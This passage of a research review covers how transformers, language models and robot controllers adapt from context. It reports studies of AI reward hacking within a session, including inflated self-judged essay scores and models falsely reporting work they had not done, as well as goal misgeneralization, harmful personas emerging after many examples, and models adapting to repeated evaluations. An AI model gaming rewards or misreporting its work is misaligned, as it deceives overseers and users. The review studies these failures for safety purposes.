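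In a harder test, the models saw examples of a rule such as "move two squares down" and had to apply it to another word. The best score on the small grid was about 40%. Some models scored over 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so most of the difficulty was in using a map they had inferred themselves. GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models, then among the leading models, did better when the words formed a line but failed almost completely on grids. The Gemini models made almost no errors when given the coordinates.

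*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result from interventions in models with up to 32 billion parameters. It tests whether relations learned in one context can be transferred to another. Both results can be true if models use structured representations for some tasks but not others.

The refund agent's internal activity might therefore reflect the 14-day limit even when its decisions do not follow it. This is another reason for the shop to state the new rule in the log.

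### Learning values from rewards

The contexts so far contain correct answers or patterns to continue. In reinforcement learning the context contains rewards instead, and the agent has to work out which situations lead to them. Temporal-difference learning is a standard way to do this. It moves the estimated value *v* of a situation *s* towards the immediate reward *r* plus the discounted value of what comes next. With a step size of one, the update is

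$$v_{l+1}(s) = v_l(s) + \Big[r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\,v_l(s') - v_l(s)\Big],$$

where $p(s' \mid s)$ is the chance that *s'* follows *s*, and γ sets how much later rewards count.

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) studies a linear transformer in which each layer performs one such update. Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B. It gives a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B, and the discount factor γ is 0.5.

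| Layers | Estimated value of A | Estimated value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Correct value | 0.667 | 1.333 |

They prove that the estimates approach the correct values as the number of layers grows. An earlier experiment arrived at these weights by training a transformer with reinforcement learning on many random environments, so they are not just a theoretical construction. Wang and colleagues prove that the weights are among those with the lowest possible training loss, which helps explain why training might find them, though they don't prove that it always will.

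The theory covers only value estimation, so the network doesn't choose actions. The main proofs also require the prompt to list every state with its exact reward and transition probabilities, which is much more than a real agent would know.

If the rewards change, the same weights give new values without any training. But the number of layers limits how many future steps the estimates can include. After four layers, the estimates in the example are 6% too low. If γ were 0.9, they would be 66% too low. A network with enough layers for tasks with quick rewards could badly undervalue actions whose benefits come later. The network also computes values from whatever rewards the context contains, so a faulty reward signal would produce faulty values.

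### Clearing the context

All these mechanisms compute their results from the context. Once an operator deletes the context, the model loses the coefficient, the copied pairs, the selected task, the new word relations and the estimated values, and responds as it did at release. The refund agent would lose both its mistaken belief that supervisors dislike refunds and the 14-day limit.

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, the examples together were enough to set the task, but no single example was necessary. If the refund agent's log works the same way, removing one misleading entry would change little while similar entries remained.

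The adaptation rule stays in the weights, so the agent can learn the same wrong lesson again from a similar log. It can also relearn the lesson by reading notes it saved elsewhere.

Developers could make a temporary change permanent. Dherin and colleagues combined the changes for up to 100 queries into one fixed change to the weights that nearly reproduced the context's effect on new queries. They did this only in a one-layer network trained on regression. If the method worked in a language model, clearing the log would no longer undo what the model had learned from it.

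## Language models: what accumulating context changes

A language model starts with far more prior knowledge than a small transformer trained on regression, so the examples in its context may conflict with what it has already learned. A growing context can change the task the model infers, the opinions it states, the character it imitates or the aim it appears to pursue. The earliest experiments were on the inferred task and used prompts whose examples had wrong answers.

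### Examples with wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models with up to 175 billion parameters on tasks such as deciding whether a post contains hate speech. Each prompt included 16 labeled examples. When the researchers replaced the correct labels with random ones, scores usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. The models seem to have used the examples mainly to recognize the kind of task, and then answered from prior knowledge.

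Unlike random labels, which give a model little reason to abandon the usual rule, consistently reversed labels point to a different one. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) describes tests in which every enthusiastic film review in the prompt was labelled "negative" and every hostile one "positive". The researchers still scored answers against the correct labels, so a model that followed its examples would score well below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers, but the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a large model for its time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given it 9.7%.

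Later training can weaken or strengthen this response. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell to 31% in the same tests, but versions with extra training in following instructions never fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that another kind of training restored the ability. The training prompts used arbitrary symbols as labels, so the model had to work out their meaning from the examples. The training included no reversed labels, yet the models became much better at following them.

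In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), even models with 40 to 70 billion parameters did not adapt completely to reversed labels. They did better than random guessing, but they stopped improving before they matched their accuracy on normal labels, even when the context was full of examples.

Test results conflict on whether smaller models can learn reversed label meanings from examples alone. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that they can't. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also reports that in-context learning does badly with reversed labels, and that fine-tuning helps. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model learned them, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The results may differ partly because the papers define success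 differently, since a model can give the reversed labels more probability without making them its most likely answer. All these tests predate the leading models of 2026.

Following contrary examples isn't always desirable. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that larger models override their prior knowledge more easily but are also more affected by mistaken labels. A refund agent that drops the 30-day rule after a few correct reversals might learn a false rule just as quickly from a few mistaken ones.

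### When a persona takes over

As examples accumulate, a model's answers may hardly change at first and then change quickly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains this pattern with Bayes' rule and tests the explanation on personas, which are characters a model can imitate.

The researchers used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a certain statement. Each set covered one persona: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism or the belief that life has no meaning. They put up to 128 questions in the context, with answers that fitted one persona, and measured the probability the model gave to the matching answer on a new question. They ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B and repeated them on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

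Let *c* be the persona, *c′* the model's usual behaviour and *x* the examples so far. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of the persona. It is negative when the persona is less likely than the usual behaviour, zero when they are equally likely, and positive when the persona is more likely. The first term on the right is the starting log-odds, and the second is the evidence from the examples.

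If all *N* examples fit the persona and count equally, the evidence grows in proportion to *N*. Earlier studies found that each further example improves a language model's predictions by less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues therefore take the evidence from the *n*th example to be proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, with α between 0 and 1. The total is then approximately

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A\,n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

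They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity to push it towards or away from a persona. In their theory, steering with strength *m* changes the log-odds by the same amount, *am*, whatever the context contains. With *b* for the starting log-odds, the full formula is

$$\text{log-odds} = b + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The researchers estimated *a*, *b*, γ and α from the model's average answers at some steering strengths, then predicted its answers at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. It was 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than the usual behaviour:

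$$N^* = \left[-\frac{b + am}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

These predicted switching points correlated with the actual ones at 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also fitted the formula, but it began to match a persona after only a few examples. In a test with reversed sentiment labels, the correlation was 0.96, and Llama-3.1-8B needed many more examples than for the personas.

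The held-out cases differed from the others only in steering strength. The estimates used contexts of every length, so the correlations don't show that someone could predict a switch from short contexts alone. The formula fits averages better than individual answers, and it fails under very strong steering, when the model's answers approach chance. Other processes could produce a similar curve, so a good fit doesn't prove that the network performs Bayesian inference.

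### What a short test can miss

Suppose a persona has a starting probability of 0.1%, there is no steering, and the evidence from *N* examples equals √*N*. The log-odds are then

$$\log\frac{0.001}{0.999} + \sqrt{N} = -6.91 + \sqrt{N}.$$

| Examples in the context | Log-odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10 | −3.7 | 2.3% |
| 24 | −2.0 | 12% |
| 48 | 0.0 | 50% |
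| 96 | 2.9 | 95% |

After ten examples, the log-odds are almost halfway to the switching point, but the probability of seeing the persona in an answer is only 2.3%. If testers ran 20 separate conversations of this length and asked one question in each, they would have a 63% chance of seeing no sign of the persona. After 48 examples, the same model would show it half the time.

If the starting probability were 1% instead of 0.1%, the switch would come after 21 examples instead of 48, although both models would seem almost free of the persona in a test without examples. Testers who can read the model's probabilities can see the log-odds move before the answers change, but they would still need to know how quickly later examples lose their influence.

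Repeating the tests after release may not solve the problem. Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that a model may adapt to tests that evaluators keep running. This could happen if the test questions and feedback stay in its context.

### Examples that fit two aims

More examples help only if they favour one explanation over another. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. In each dialogue, the computer asked the user for the values of two unknown letters and then gave the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied "6".

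The model had instructions in its prompt to give the value once it knew all the variables, and it could do the arithmetic. But it behaved as if its aim were to ask at least one question before answering. Shah and colleagues therefore classify this as goal misgeneralization rather than a lack of skill.

Both aims fit all ten dialogues equally well, so the evidence term in Bayes' rule is zero. A hundred more dialogues with two unknowns would leave it at zero, but a single dialogue without unknowns would count against the unintended aim. The refund agent could face the same problem if every reversed approval in its log was for a late request that mentioned a defect. The log would then be equally good evidence for refusing late requests and for refusing requests that mention a defect.

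### Chasing a score within one session

When the context contains scores, a model can learn what raises them. Reward hacking means getting a higher score without doing better at what the score is supposed to measure. The term usually refers to models that learn through weight updates, but reward hacking can also happen within one context.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model act as both writer and judge. The judge scored a college-application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the writer revised it. They did this five times for each of 23 human-written essays, and repeated the process with different amounts of history in the context. Three human annotators then scored each version using the same criteria as the judge.

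With GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Another copy of the judge, which hadn't seen the earlier rounds, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore seems to come from the history rather than from a general inability to judge essays. When the writer and judge saw different amounts of history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. A developer could have a judge without the history check the final version.

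In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) let models attempt a task several times in one context. After each unsuccessful attempt, the model saw its reward and had to reflect on how to improve. The only way to earn a high reward was to break the intended rules, for example by reporting work the model hadn't done. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with repeated reflection. The highest rate among the other models was 97%.

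After 10,000 single attempts without a case, a tester could be 95% confident that the rate per attempt was below about 0.03%. That bound could be correct for single attempts and still not predict what happens with repeated feedback. The percentages from these tasks don't estimate how often models would cheat in ordinary work, because the tasks offered no honest way to succeed. In the most serious test, where the model could change its own reward function, neither model tested did so without further training.

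The studies differ on whether stronger models are safer. Pan and colleagues found less reward hacking with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, while McKee-Reid and colleagues found that more capable models broke the rules more often and after fewer attempts. Both results make sense if stronger models are better both at judging essays and at finding whatever earns a reward.

A newer paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, looks for the same failure in agents that repeatedly revise code. It analyses thousands of runs with three frontier models to check whether gains on the measure the agent can see carry over to separate, more realistic tasks.

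### Debate and reading

A model's stated opinions can change even when it has no score to maximize. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that added material to their context, and then asked the question again. They also had the models choose between tools that implied different positions, before and after the task, to see whether their actions changed.

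In one task, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to grant a risky request. In another, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The table shows how often the models changed their positions.

| Model | Stated opinion after debate | Action after debate | Stated opinion after reading | Action after reading |
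|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

GPT-5's stated opinion changed even more often, in 72.7% of cases, when another model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. Grok 4, which took part only in the reading and research tests, changed its stated opinion in 27.2% of cases after reading. Changes were usually smaller when models did their own web research, possibly because the research agents kept short excerpts and summaries instead of long texts.

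Asking a model for its opinion does not reliably show whether its actions have changed. After debates, Claude 4 Sonnet's actions changed more often than its stated opinions. In longer persuasion tests with GPT-5 and Claude, stated opinions changed mostly early on, while actions kept changing as the conversation continued.

These percentages don't measure error, because a good argument can justify changing one's mind. A model that was undecided about a dilemma might also give a different answer the second time without any debate. This is less likely to explain the reading results, since stated opinions consistently moved towards the politics of the text. Geng and colleagues measured the changes immediately, so the results don't show how long the changes last or what would happen if a system stored them in memory.

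To find out which passages caused the changes, the researchers removed the sentences most closely related to each survey question. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed its answer in 83% to 90% of cases after reading conservative texts, even with up to 200 sentences removed. The overall slant of a text may therefore matter more than what it says about a particular subject. The evidence from DeepSeek-V3.1 is weaker, because it changed its answer in about 17% of cases after reading the full conservative texts but in only 7% with 200 sentences removed.

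### From narrow examples to broad behaviour

A change of persona could affect behaviour that the examples never mention. Evidence for this comes from fine-tuning, where training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave much more widely (emergent misalignment). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examines why the effect is much stronger on some questions than on others. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted its answer afterwards, which suggests that how widely the misbehaviour spreads depends on what the model had already learned.

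Fine-tuning changes the weights, so these results don't directly show what examples in a context would do. But Bayes' rule suggests how context could have a similar effect. If bad examples on one subject are more likely to come from a generally harmful persona than from the model's usual one, each example adds evidence for the harmful persona, and so for harmful behavior on other subjects too.

The experiments on context support only part of this argument. Bigelow and colleagues tested new questions about the same persona as the examples, so their results show spread only within one questionnaire. Grok 4's answers on political subjects changed even without the most relevant sentences. That is a wider effect, but a change of political opinion isn't the same as misbehaviour.

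### Learning from feedback and new material

Experience within a session can also make a system much better at its intended task. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, gives agents at least 12 hours for tasks such as improving a large program or proving a theorem. The agents can submit work repeatedly, and a separate judge scores it using criteria the agents can't see.

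In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 had 12 hours for each of 17 tasks. When it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback, it scored an average of 43.0 out of 100. When it instead made six two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, its best scores averaged 36.1. The difference shows that the agent benefited from its earlier experience, not just from having more chances.

That experience included saved files as well as context. To measure the value of context, the researchers compared a version of the model that could read 200,000 tokens with one that could read one million. Both could save files. Across 42 tasks, the version with the longer context scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours.

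Newer models also learn faster. On 18 tasks where models scored similarly on their first attempts, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained about eight times as much in two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). A larger share of GPT-5.5's submissions were improvements, so more frequent attempts don't fully explain its larger gain.

Averaged over all 134 tasks, scores followed a smooth curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^\beta}.$$

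Here *t* is the time spent on the task, $S_{\max}$ is the highest score the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time needed to reach half that score, and β sets the curve's steepness. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the later average scores with a typical error of less than one point. Scores on individual tasks were much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. A developer might therefore be able to forecast the average benefit of adaptation without knowing when a particular agent's behaviour will change.

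*EdgeBench* scores an agent by its best result so far, so a failed attempt takes time but doesn't lower the score. In one 12-hour run, only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Scoring this way makes sense when an agent can discard bad drafts, but a refund agent's failed attempts would be wrong decisions about real customers.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether models can learn new material by reading it. Experts prepared 500 contexts, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product, and wrote 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, the best of ten leading models at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

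To solve a task, an answer had to meet every criterion, and tasks averaged 16.6 criteria. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each one would solve only about a quarter of the tasks, so a model could learn much of the material and still score low. But GPT-5.1 also made basic mistakes. It ignored relevant material in 55% of its failures and misused it in 62%, and some failures involved both.

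GPT-5.1 solved 24% to 25% of tasks when the context stated the necessary facts, rules or procedures. It solved 18% when it had to discover a pattern in data or work out how a simulated environment behaved. A refund agent that has to infer the 14-day limit from reversed decisions faces the second, harder kind of task.

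## Agents and robots: adapting in unfamiliar environments

With robots, it is easy to measure how much adaptation helps. Researchers can remove a robot's leg, run an adapting controller and a fixed one along the same path, and compare how far each strays. In theory, the best policy for an unfamiliar environment generally uses memory, but engineers can't predict from this whether a particular trained controller will cope with a particular change.

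### Missing legs and new ground

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, gave a small six-legged robot a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. A planner uses these predictions to choose the next move. Before each move, the system takes one gradient step on its last *M* observations:

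$$\theta' = \theta + \psi\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=t-M}^{t-1}\log \hat{p}_\theta(s_{m+1}\mid s_m, a_m).$$

Here $s_m$ and $a_m$ are the state and action at step *m*, and $\hat{p}_\theta$ is the probability the network gave to what happened next. Meta-training chose the starting weights θ so that one such update, of size ψ, would improve the next few predictions. After each move, the system resets its weights to θ and adapts again using its latest observations. Although its weights change, it keeps what it learns for at most *M* steps, much like a model with a short context.

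The researchers trained the network on carpet, styrofoam and turf, with about 30 minutes of data from each. On these surfaces adaptation made little difference. Across 12 combinations of surface and path, the adapting robot did better than one with a fixed network in five cases, worse in six and equally well in one. But it did much better than the fixed one in conditions that had not occurred in training: after losing a leg, on a slope, when pulling a load and when its position readings were wrong.

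Letting a system learn during use can make it perform worse if it wasn't trained to adapt. Nagabandi and colleagues also tested an ordinary network that took gradient steps during use but had no such training. In simulations that needed a fast response, such as when a joint failed mid-run, it did worse than the fixed network because it adapted too slowly.

In two simulated tests, the meta-trained system beat a fixed network that had unlimited training data from the test environment. In one, the robot ran across floating blocks that each moved differently underfoot, so it had to keep adjusting.

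Damage can also get worse over time. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) simulated a six-legged robot in which two legs gradually lost all their power over seven episodes. The agents trained on 12 of the 15 possible pairs of legs and were tested on the other three. The meta-trained agent did worse than its rivals in the first episode, caught up after one or two more, and was well ahead by the sixth, so a one-episode test would have favoured the wrong agent. Continuing ordinary training during use was no better than not adapting, and sometimes worse.

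### Opponents that learn

Al-Shedivat and colleagues then had simulated robots wrestle for 100 rounds against an opponent that improved after every round. The opponent improved through 90 practice matches per round, while each robot had only three matches per round to learn from.

They compared three ways of adapting. One agent used the RL² design of Duan and colleagues, which learns from context with fixed weights. Another continued ordinary training, and a third updated its weights in a way it had learned during meta-training. Averaged over nine pairings of robot types, the RL² agent won 32% of the last 25 rounds, the agent that continued ordinary training won 33%, and the third agent won 43%. The third agent had the highest win rate in eight of the nine pairings, though many of the differences were within the margin of error.

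The meta-trained agent had an advantage only when it had little experience to learn from. With more than 50 matches per round, the agent that continued ordinary training learned to compete with the improving opponent. The meta-trained agent did about equally well with three matches or 90, because its adaptation rule always made three gradient steps from the same starting point. A rule that adapts quickly from a little evidence may therefore be unable to use additional evidence.

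Meta-training failed when the opponent changed too fast. In a separate experiment, the opponent made one to ten updates for each of the agent's. The agent ended training with a non-negative reward only when the opponent made four or fewer. These failures occurred during training, so they aren't direct evidence of how a trained agent would handle a fast-changing opponent. But the method assumes that experience from one round is informative about the next, which becomes less true the more the opponent changes between rounds.

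### Longer memory and more varied bodies

Most walking controllers use a few hundred milliseconds of history. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a transformer whose memory can reach back about 18 seconds and can include earlier attempts that ended in a fall. Its weights stay fixed after training. They trained it in simulation on randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and varied the robots' mass, joints and motors. None of these robots copied a real model.

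They then tested it on simulations of ten real robots, with 1,000 environments for each. The score is the robot's progress towards a goal, from 0 to 1. The last column is for TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles.

| Controller | Average over ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Short memory, with a description of the robot's body | 0.78 | 0.07 |
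| Recurrent network with the same training as LocoFormer | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Specialist trained on the robot being tested | 0.99 | 1.00 |

LocoFormer had no description of the robot's body, yet it did better than the controller that had one. That controller's memory covered only 64 steps, a little over a second at 50 steps per second. A longer memory can reveal things that a description leaves out or gets wrong, such as a worn motor.

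The recurrent network scored low despite its varied training, so varied training isn't enough if a network can't make good use of its history. The specialist scored slightly higher than LocoFormer, so a company that knows exactly which robot it will use gains little from general adaptation unless the robot later changes.

The ten robots were new to LocoFormer, but all belonged to broad types included in its training. Liu and colleagues also made the random variation twice as large as in training. The controller stayed upright longer when it had more time to adapt, and it continued to benefit from using its history for several seconds. In demonstrations on real robots, it walked on three legs when one knee was locked and switched from rolling to walking when its wheels were locked, both without retraining.

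LocoFormer sometimes fell at first and did better on the next attempt because it still had the fall in its memory. A heavy robot that has to fall to learn could injure someone or break before it can apply what it learned.

### When recent history isn't enough

A controller's settings determine how strongly it reacts to errors, and the best settings depend on the machine and its surroundings. Sanghvi, Folk and Taylor's *OCCAM* (2024) adjusts these settings during use, and its tests separate learning from context from learning through weight updates. A network predicts how well each possible choice of settings would perform, using recent sensor readings and commands as context. Its prediction is

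$$\hat{y} = \Phi w,$$

where Φ is the network's output for those settings in that context, and *w* is a short list of adjustable weights. After trying some settings for a few seconds, the system compares the measured performance *y* with its prediction and updates the weights:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + K(y - \Phi w).$$

*K* controls the size of the correction and depends on how uncertain the system is. Suppose there is one weight, Φ is 1, and the system predicts an error of 5 cm but measures 15 cm. If *K* is 0.5, its next prediction for the same settings is 10 cm.

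The researchers also ran a version that used the context but never updated *w*. They compared both with fixed settings that experts had chosen by hand. The table gives the average final reward and, in brackets, the share of runs that ended in a crash. "Familiar" machines had properties such as mass and friction within the training range, and "unfamiliar" ones did not.

| Simulated test | Fixed settings | Context only | Context and weight updates |
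|---|---|---|---|
| Race car, familiar | 0.50 (0%) | 0.47 (2%) | 0.44 (4%) |
| Race car, unfamiliar | 0.25 (8%) | 0.22 (37.3%) | 0.40 (13.4%) |
| Drone, familiar | 1.15 (47.9%) | 1.94 (32.5%) | 1.82 (37.5%) |
| Drone, unfamiliar | 0.72 (33.8%) | 1.08 (27.3%) | 1.40 (26.3%) |
| Four-legged robot, familiar | 0.66 (14.7%) | 0.76 (5.6%) | 0.74 (8.7%) |
| Four-legged robot, unfamiliar | 0.69 (8.8%) | 0.73 (6.7%) | 0.75 (6.3%) |

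Context alone worked as well as the full system on familiar machines. On unfamiliar ones, it did slightly worse with the four-legged robot and much worse with the race car. As with Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's transformers, tests under familiar conditions would not have shown which system was safer.

On unfamiliar race cars, the full system earned the highest reward but crashed more often than the fixed settings did. An operator who cared mainly about avoiding crashes would have done better not to adapt.

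Sanghvi and colleagues then added wind, which the training simulations had left out. With the full system, a simulated drone strayed from its path by an average of 7 cm. A classical adaptive controller, which estimates the disturbance and counteracts it, had an average error of 10 cm. The version with context alone had an error of 30 cm, the largest of any method tested.

These results show a limit of giving the network only its last 25 sensor readings and commands, which did not include how well its earlier settings had performed. A longer record that included this performance might have let the network detect its mistakes. LocoFormer has a longer memory and more varied training, but it had no comparable test with a kind of disturbance absent from its training.

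The full system also worked on a real drone. When the drone carried an extra 5 grams, about a fifth of its mass, its height error was 54% lower than with the fixed settings and 17% lower than with the classical controller. The researchers trained the network for this test on the wider range of conditions, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

### Staying within a budget while learning

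In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can do its dangerous exploration in a simulator, and developers can release it once it behaves safely. With in-context reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error while its weights stay fixed, so some of this exploration happens after release. Its early mistakes then happen in the real environment and may do harm even if it later learns to behave perfectly.

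Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the agent a cost as well as a reward for each action. Their method, SCARED, aims for the highest total reward over *K* episodes while keeping the expected cost of every episode within a budget δ:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta \ \text{ for every } k.$$

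Here $G(\tau_k)$ is the reward from episode *k*, and $G_c(\tau_k)$ is its cost. Suppose the budget is 5 and four episodes have expected costs of 12, 4, 2 and 2. The average is 5, but the first episode exceeds the budget. Because SCARED applies the budget to each episode, the agent can't make up for a dangerous start by being careful later.

During training, SCARED subtracts a penalty from the reward:

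$$\lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left\{\mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta,\ 0\right\}.$$

In the example, the first episode is 7 over budget, so the penalty is 7λ. If unused budget in later episodes could offset this excess, the total would be 7 − 1 − 3 − 3 = 0, and there would be no penalty. Training raises λ whenever the worst episode goes over budget.

In one test, the agent starts in the middle of a 9×9 grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. It can see only its own position. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping on an obstacle. The map stays the same from episode to episode, so the agent can learn where the obstacles are by hitting them. The goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edges in the test.

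Moeini and colleagues prove that the training and test maps become completely different as the preference for placing obstacles near the centre in training, and near the edge in the test, grows without limit. Their experiments used a moderate preference. By the formula in their main text, a corner square was about 17 times less likely than the centre square to be chosen for an obstacle in training, and about 17 times more likely in the test. So the agent could still have met obstacles near the edges in training, but less often.

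As SCARED's history grew, its rewards rose and its safety violations fell, both on the grid and in similar tests with simulated robots. It beat all the other methods tested. With a higher limit on violations, it took more risks while exploring and earned more reward, and nearly all its episodes stayed within the limit. SafeMeta, one of the other methods, updated its weights after release. In tests with new target speeds, it earned high rewards but didn't reduce its safety violations.

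In *OCCAM*, by contrast, weight updates did better than context alone. The learners in the two comparisons had different information. SCARED's context included the cost of every earlier action, whereas the context in *OCCAM* left out the results of earlier choices. SafeMeta used earlier episodes to adjust its weights but had no record of them when it chose an action. Having a record of what went wrong may matter more than whether the system learns through its context or its weights.

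SCARED can still choose an action that is likely to exceed the budget, because the budget is only one of the inputs to its fixed network. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a separate check on each action. A second network estimates the action's future cost *Q*, and the system compares this with the remaining budget *B*. If *Q* is larger, it multiplies the action's probability by

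$$e^{-(Q-B)}$$

and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. With a remaining budget of 3 and an estimated cost of 5, the factor is about 0.14, so the agent becomes less likely to take the action but still might. After a short period of adaptation, the check raised rewards in four of five tests, and average costs were the same or lower in all five.

The cost estimates also come from training and may be wrong in an unfamiliar environment. The paper's proof accounts for this by including the estimation errors in its bound. Kwon and colleagues limit only the average cost across episodes, so the costs of 12, 4, 2 and 2 in the example above would meet their stated goal.

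Both methods limit expected cost, which can be low even when a rare disaster is possible. An episode with a 1% chance of costing 500 has an expected cost of 5, the same as one that always costs 5. Someone also has to define the costs in advance, so the limit doesn't cover hazards that nobody thought of.

### Trusting a misleading partner

An agent can receive clear evidence of a mistake and still not use it. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit five coloured spheres in a hidden order. It gained a point for visiting the correct next sphere and lost one for visiting a wrong sphere, and it could see its past rewards. Training sometimes included a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

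The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following it and losing points, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. It still avoided obstacles and kept up with its partner, but it used these skills to follow the partner rather than to visit the spheres in the right order.

Shah and colleagues compare this with a failure of skill. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent that does nothing scores about zero, but the one that followed the bad partner scored well below zero, so being good at adapting can make the outcome worse once an agent has the wrong goal.

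Because the partner was never wrong in training, trusting the partner over the rewards worked just as well as checking the rewards. The refund agent could have the same fault if its written instructions and its supervisors' decisions never disagreed in training. It might then keep applying the 30-day rule in its instructions, no matter how many reversals appeared in its log.

The earlier CoinRun experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues, which Shah and colleagues repeated, shows a similar failure without this kind of feedback. CoinRun is a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it was apparently reaching the coin only by accident. The agent wasn't penalized for running past the coin, so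 it had no immediate sign of its mistake, while the agent with the bad partner had one after every wrong sphere.

More varied training fixed the CoinRun agent, which learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins placed at random in just the last fifth. The designers of the sphere-visiting agent similarly suggested training it with a wider range of partners. But developers have to know what to vary, and Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world never change during training. Their example is a scheduling assistant that learns to book restaurant tables before a pandemic and keeps booking them after it starts.

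They also suggest keeping several policies that all fit the training data and asking a person when the policies would choose different actions. With the misleading partner, a policy that follows the partner and one that follows the rewards would disagree soon after the first penalty. A system that acts only when all its policies agree may ask for help too often to be useful. Plaut and colleagues met the same difficulty in their work on asking a mentor for help.

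### An agent that cuts down its forest

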